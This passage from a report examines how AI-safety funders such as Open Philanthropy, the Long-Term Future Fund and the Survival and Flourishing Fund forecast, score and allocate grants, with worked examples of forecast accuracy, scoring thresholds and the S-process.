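| Value per dollar, compared with the bar | 3 times | 1.2 times |
| Gain over keeping the money | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Hours to investigate | 10 | 40 |
| Gain per hour | $20,000 | $50,000 |

The small grant is two and a half times as good per dollar, but a funder short of time should investigate the large one first. Coefficient Giving's recent choices fit this pattern. Most of its grants above $20 million in AI safety, biosecurity and related areas date from 2026, although it attributes this to confidence in the teams it funds. To help a funder choose what to investigate, an evaluator would have to estimate the hours each investigation would take as well as the value of the grant.

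### How accurate the grant forecasts were

Open Philanthropy's staff began making numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. They wanted to write down the predictions implicit in their decisions so that they could check them later. Grant write-ups have an optional section for forecasts, where the investigator might estimate a 30% chance that the grantee will produce a particular result by the end of the next year.

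Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed 2,850 of these forecasts from all the organisation's causes. Staff had scored 743 of them as true or false. He measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The staff's average was 0.217. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who used only forecasts of 68% or 32% would do about as well, since 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176.

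Staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as they had predicted. But forecasts of 90% or more came true only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight of these, though so many misses would be unlikely if the probabilities had been accurate. Staff's main weakness was in distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Prieto put this ability, called resolution, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. He noted that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and was unsure whether spending longer would be worth it.

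Most of the published examples concern matters such as hiring, new offices and whether the funder would want to renew the grant. The one closest to a forecast of research value gives a 75% chance that a trusted expert would call the grantee's work "very good" after two years, so it again relies on peer opinion. An investigator can predict hiring well without knowing how much risk the new staff will avert.

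The person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and may have been lenient in doubtful cases. A reader suggested that some investigators had inflated their 90% forecasts to get a grant approved, and asked how forecasts affected decisions. Someone at Open Philanthropy replied that they were not sure, but thought decision-makers treated forecasts as one piece of evidence among others.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's votes

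The Long-Term Future Fund decides which grants to make by scoring applications. In April 2019 its managers used a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes a more formal procedure, in use by August 2023. One manager assesses an application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores, and the fund makes the grant if the average passes a threshold. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it approved 263 of 878 applications, worth about $9.1 million.

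To show donors what more money would buy, two of the fund's staff ranked six months of applications by average score and added up the costs from the top. They could then match each threshold to a budget:

| Threshold | When it applied | Six-month budget it matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Before November 2022 | $7.5 million |
| 2.5 | November 2022 to July 2023 | $5 million |
| 2.9 | August 2023 | Between $1 million and $5 million |

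The fund's threshold for making a grant rises when donations fall short. The staff illustrated each budget with invented but representative grants. With $100,000, the fund would still pay $55,000 for a theoretical computer scientist to look for new ways that advanced models fail. With $10 million, it would also pay $2,000 for a student to present an alignment paper that the managers did not consider particularly impactful.

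Managers use the scores mainly to judge how likely a grant is to reach the threshold, not to measure its value, and they take less care when the answer is obvious. A grant that scores 4 is not necessarily twice as good as one that scores 2, and the scale, like the one in the *TASTE* study, is poorly suited to very large ratios. This matters little when the fund only has to accept or reject a fixed request, but the scores can't be used to decide which grantee should get ten times as much money.

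Averaging also favours proposals that nobody dislikes. Scores of 5, 4 and −1 average 2.7, which would have passed in June 2023 but failed in August. Three scores of 3 would have passed at any of these thresholds.

The fund did not report in that post how much managers' scores for the same application differ. It acknowledged that its combined ranking probably represents no individual manager's views very well, and that some managers would object to funding any biosecurity work on a budget of $100,000. Even modest disagreement would matter, because if managers' scores for one application typically vary by a point, the average of three scores will typically be off by about 0.6, more than the 0.4 between the 2.5 and 2.9 thresholds.

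The AI Risk Mitigation Fund uses the same scale and planned a threshold of between 2.5 and 3, according to *Our grantmaking process*. Donors may learn more from descriptions of borderline grants than from either figure. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024) shows where the fund drew the line by describing disguised versions of grants its managers had narrowly accepted or rejected.

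### How the S-process turns curves into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his donations. Its method is the nearest that any of these funders comes to the relative values in Sempere's experiments. Evaluators, called recommenders, say how much good each further dollar would do at each organisation, and a program uses their answers to divide the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that the S stands for "simulation", because users can see what would happen if Tallinn trusted different recommenders with different amounts. In outline, a round goes like this:

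1. Tallinn chooses the recommenders. In 2025 there were twelve, with six on a Main Track and three each on tracks for freedom and fairness.
2. The recommenders declare conflicts of interest, and the group votes on who must stay out of which decisions.
3. Each recommender draws a curve for every organisation. In an earlier round they set it with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between. The curve can never rise.
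4. The recommenders meet several times to discuss the organisations they disagree on most, and revise their curves.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs.
6. The program takes the recommenders in turn. Each gives $1,000 to the organisation where they think it would do most good, allowing for what it has already received, until the money runs out.

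In 2025 Tallinn could also adjust the amounts at the end.

Suppose that one recommender directs $300,000 between two organisations. She thinks the first dollar to organisation A is worth 1, and that A could use up to $400,000. The first dollar to B is worth 0.75, and B could use up to $300,000. If the values fall in a straight line, then after A has received *a* thousand dollars and B has received *b* thousand,

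value of the next dollar to A = 1 − *a*/400

value of the next dollar to B = 0.75 × (1 − *b*/300)

The first $100,000 goes to A, whose value then falls to 0.75, the same as B's. From there the program splits the money equally, and it finishes with $200,000 for A and $100,000 for B. The next dollar would be worth 0.5 at either organisation. Small changes to the example show how the method behaves:

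| Change to the example | A receives | B receives | Tallinn keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| A persuades her that it could use $800,000 | $267,000 | $33,000 | $0 |
| She values a dollar saved for a later round at 0.6 | $160,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| She directs $150,000, and another recommender who thinks B worthless directs the rest | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| The program averages those two recommenders' curves | $267,000 | $33,000 | $0 |

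In the second row, A gains $67,000 by presenting bigger plans, although the first dollar given to it is worth no more than before. A recommender in the earlier round saw this happen and advised applicants to ask for plenty of money. The third row uses an option called "hold", which lets a recommender return money and serves as the recommender's own bar for funding.

In the fourth row, B loses nothing when half the money passes to someone who thinks it worthless. The sceptic gives all $150,000 to A. The first recommender sees that A now needs less from her, so she gives it only $50,000 and sends her other $100,000 to B. The result would be the same if the sceptic thought B did harm, because the sceptic can only withhold money. However, recommenders in the earlier round tried to talk each other out of grants they considered harmful, and sometimes succeeded. The published figures would be misleading,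 since they would show the first recommender giving twice as much to B as to A, although she rates A higher.

The last row, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, is a remedy for this. It is a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's curves, and it was already part of the process in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In 2025 it directed $3.6 million of the round's $34.3 million in recommendations, so individual enthusiasm still decided where most of the money went.

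### How far the recommenders differed

*SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) counts about $29 million of the 2025 total as going to AI. The fund publishes the amount that each track gave to each organisation, but not individual recommenders' curves. Some of the amounts differ enormously:

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Averaged curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
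| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

Of the 88 recommendations in the published list, 33 drew on only one of the three tracks, and nine drew on all three. These counts overstate the disagreement, because a recommender who likes an organisation has no reason to add money once someone else has met its needs. Conflicts of interest can also distort the figures. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If they had to stay out of the decision on its funding, the track lost the two people most likely to support it. The last two organisations show the opposite pattern: many people gave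 them moderate support, but no single track gave them most of their money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that results vary with who reviews them, and that a rejected organisation may do better next year with new recommenders. Its three Freedom Track recommenders directed $14 million, although the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. The six Main Track recommenders directed $15 million.

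The curves also don't show how strongly a recommender feels. The recommender in the earlier round thought honest estimates of organisations' impact should have differed by orders of magnitude, but nobody entered such numbers. If the recommender in the example thought A's first dollar was worth a thousand times as much as B's, the program would give all $300,000 to A. Numbers within a factor of two or three spread the money more evenly and look more reasonable to colleagues.

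In that round, how strongly a recommender favoured a grant made little difference, because there was more money than good projects to fund. Any recommender given the whole $9.6 million would have returned a substantial part of it. An organisation therefore needed only one recommender who thought a grant to it was better than holding the money. Relative values are most useful to a funder who has to turn down good projects for lack of money.

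### Grants that depend on the next panel's numbers

SFF also uses the curves to decide whom to trust with future money. About 40 people, called Speculators, can recommend quick grants before a round is over. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains how the round's valuations then change their budgets, using an invented Speculator called Alice. She has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for an institute. In the next round, the recommenders' curves imply that those $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 would have done at the value of the round's best dollar. Tallinn has set aside enough to multiply all such values by three, so Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 and now has

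$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000

If the panel had valued the same grant at $10,000, she would have ended with $180,000. The scheme resembles the forecasting system that Sempere hoped to build in 2022.

Alice does best by predicting what the next panel will like. This tests her judgment well only if the panel can recognise valuable work. Neither she nor the panel gets much evidence about results, because the fund generally does not track grantees after a grant. Panels and Speculators sometimes disagree. In 2025, seven recipients had already received a combined $590,000 more in speculation grants than the round recommended for them. One of them, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, had received $235,000, and the recommenders thought $85,000 was right.

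### Whether the estimates are too noisy or funders too busy

One explanation for funders' limited use of the models is that the estimates contain too little information. The *TASTE* researchers barely agreed about proposals, and the adjustment Karnofsky recommended removes most of a very high but noisy estimate. An investigator who has talked to the applicant and read their earlier work may reasonably think such an estimate would not change the decision.

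The other explanation is that funders lack the time to make such estimates. Coefficient Giving's numbers allow a rough check. A grantmaker who moves $30 million in a 2,000-hour year moves $15,000 an hour. Sempere's experiment took up to five hours per grant, so a similar estimate would delay up to $75,000 of other grants. If the delay lasts a year and research loses 20% of its value in that time, the rate CAIS used, the loss is $15,000, or 1.5% of a $1 million grant. For a grantmaker who moves $100 million a year, the loss is 5%. The estimate would therefore be worth making if it improved the use of the money by a few per cent.

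For a $100,000 grant, the same loss is 15% to 50%, which is hard to justify, so lack of time is a good reason to skip a model for small grants. For grants of tens of millions of dollars, lack of time explains skipping the model only if funders also expect to learn almost nothing from building one. They may be right, but none of these funders has published a test of that.

Incentives may matter too, though the evidence is indirect. Publishing an estimate rather than a paragraph of reasons gives critics something to check, as Sempere and Hazem found. An SFF recommender whose curves differ too much from everyone else's risks not being invited back. Nobody outside these organisations can reward a funder for accurate estimates, because the grantees need the money and the donors rarely see the results.

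In 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff and one of their critics argued about the shortage of time. The critic, who has sometimes served as an SFF recommender, pointed out that SFF brings in temporary evaluators who move millions of dollars within a month or two on common-sense judgments. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well.

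A senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that an organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from other donors, staff may not have had time to reassess it since its last grant, or more money might do some good but still fall below the return that Coefficient Giving requires. Staff evidently have some idea of that return, even if they judge it without a formal model. The grantmaker also suspected that SFF's evaluators would sometimes decide differently if they had more time and knew what he knew. Most of his new staff's hours would go to planning and to finding founders for new projects, which takes far longer than answering applications.
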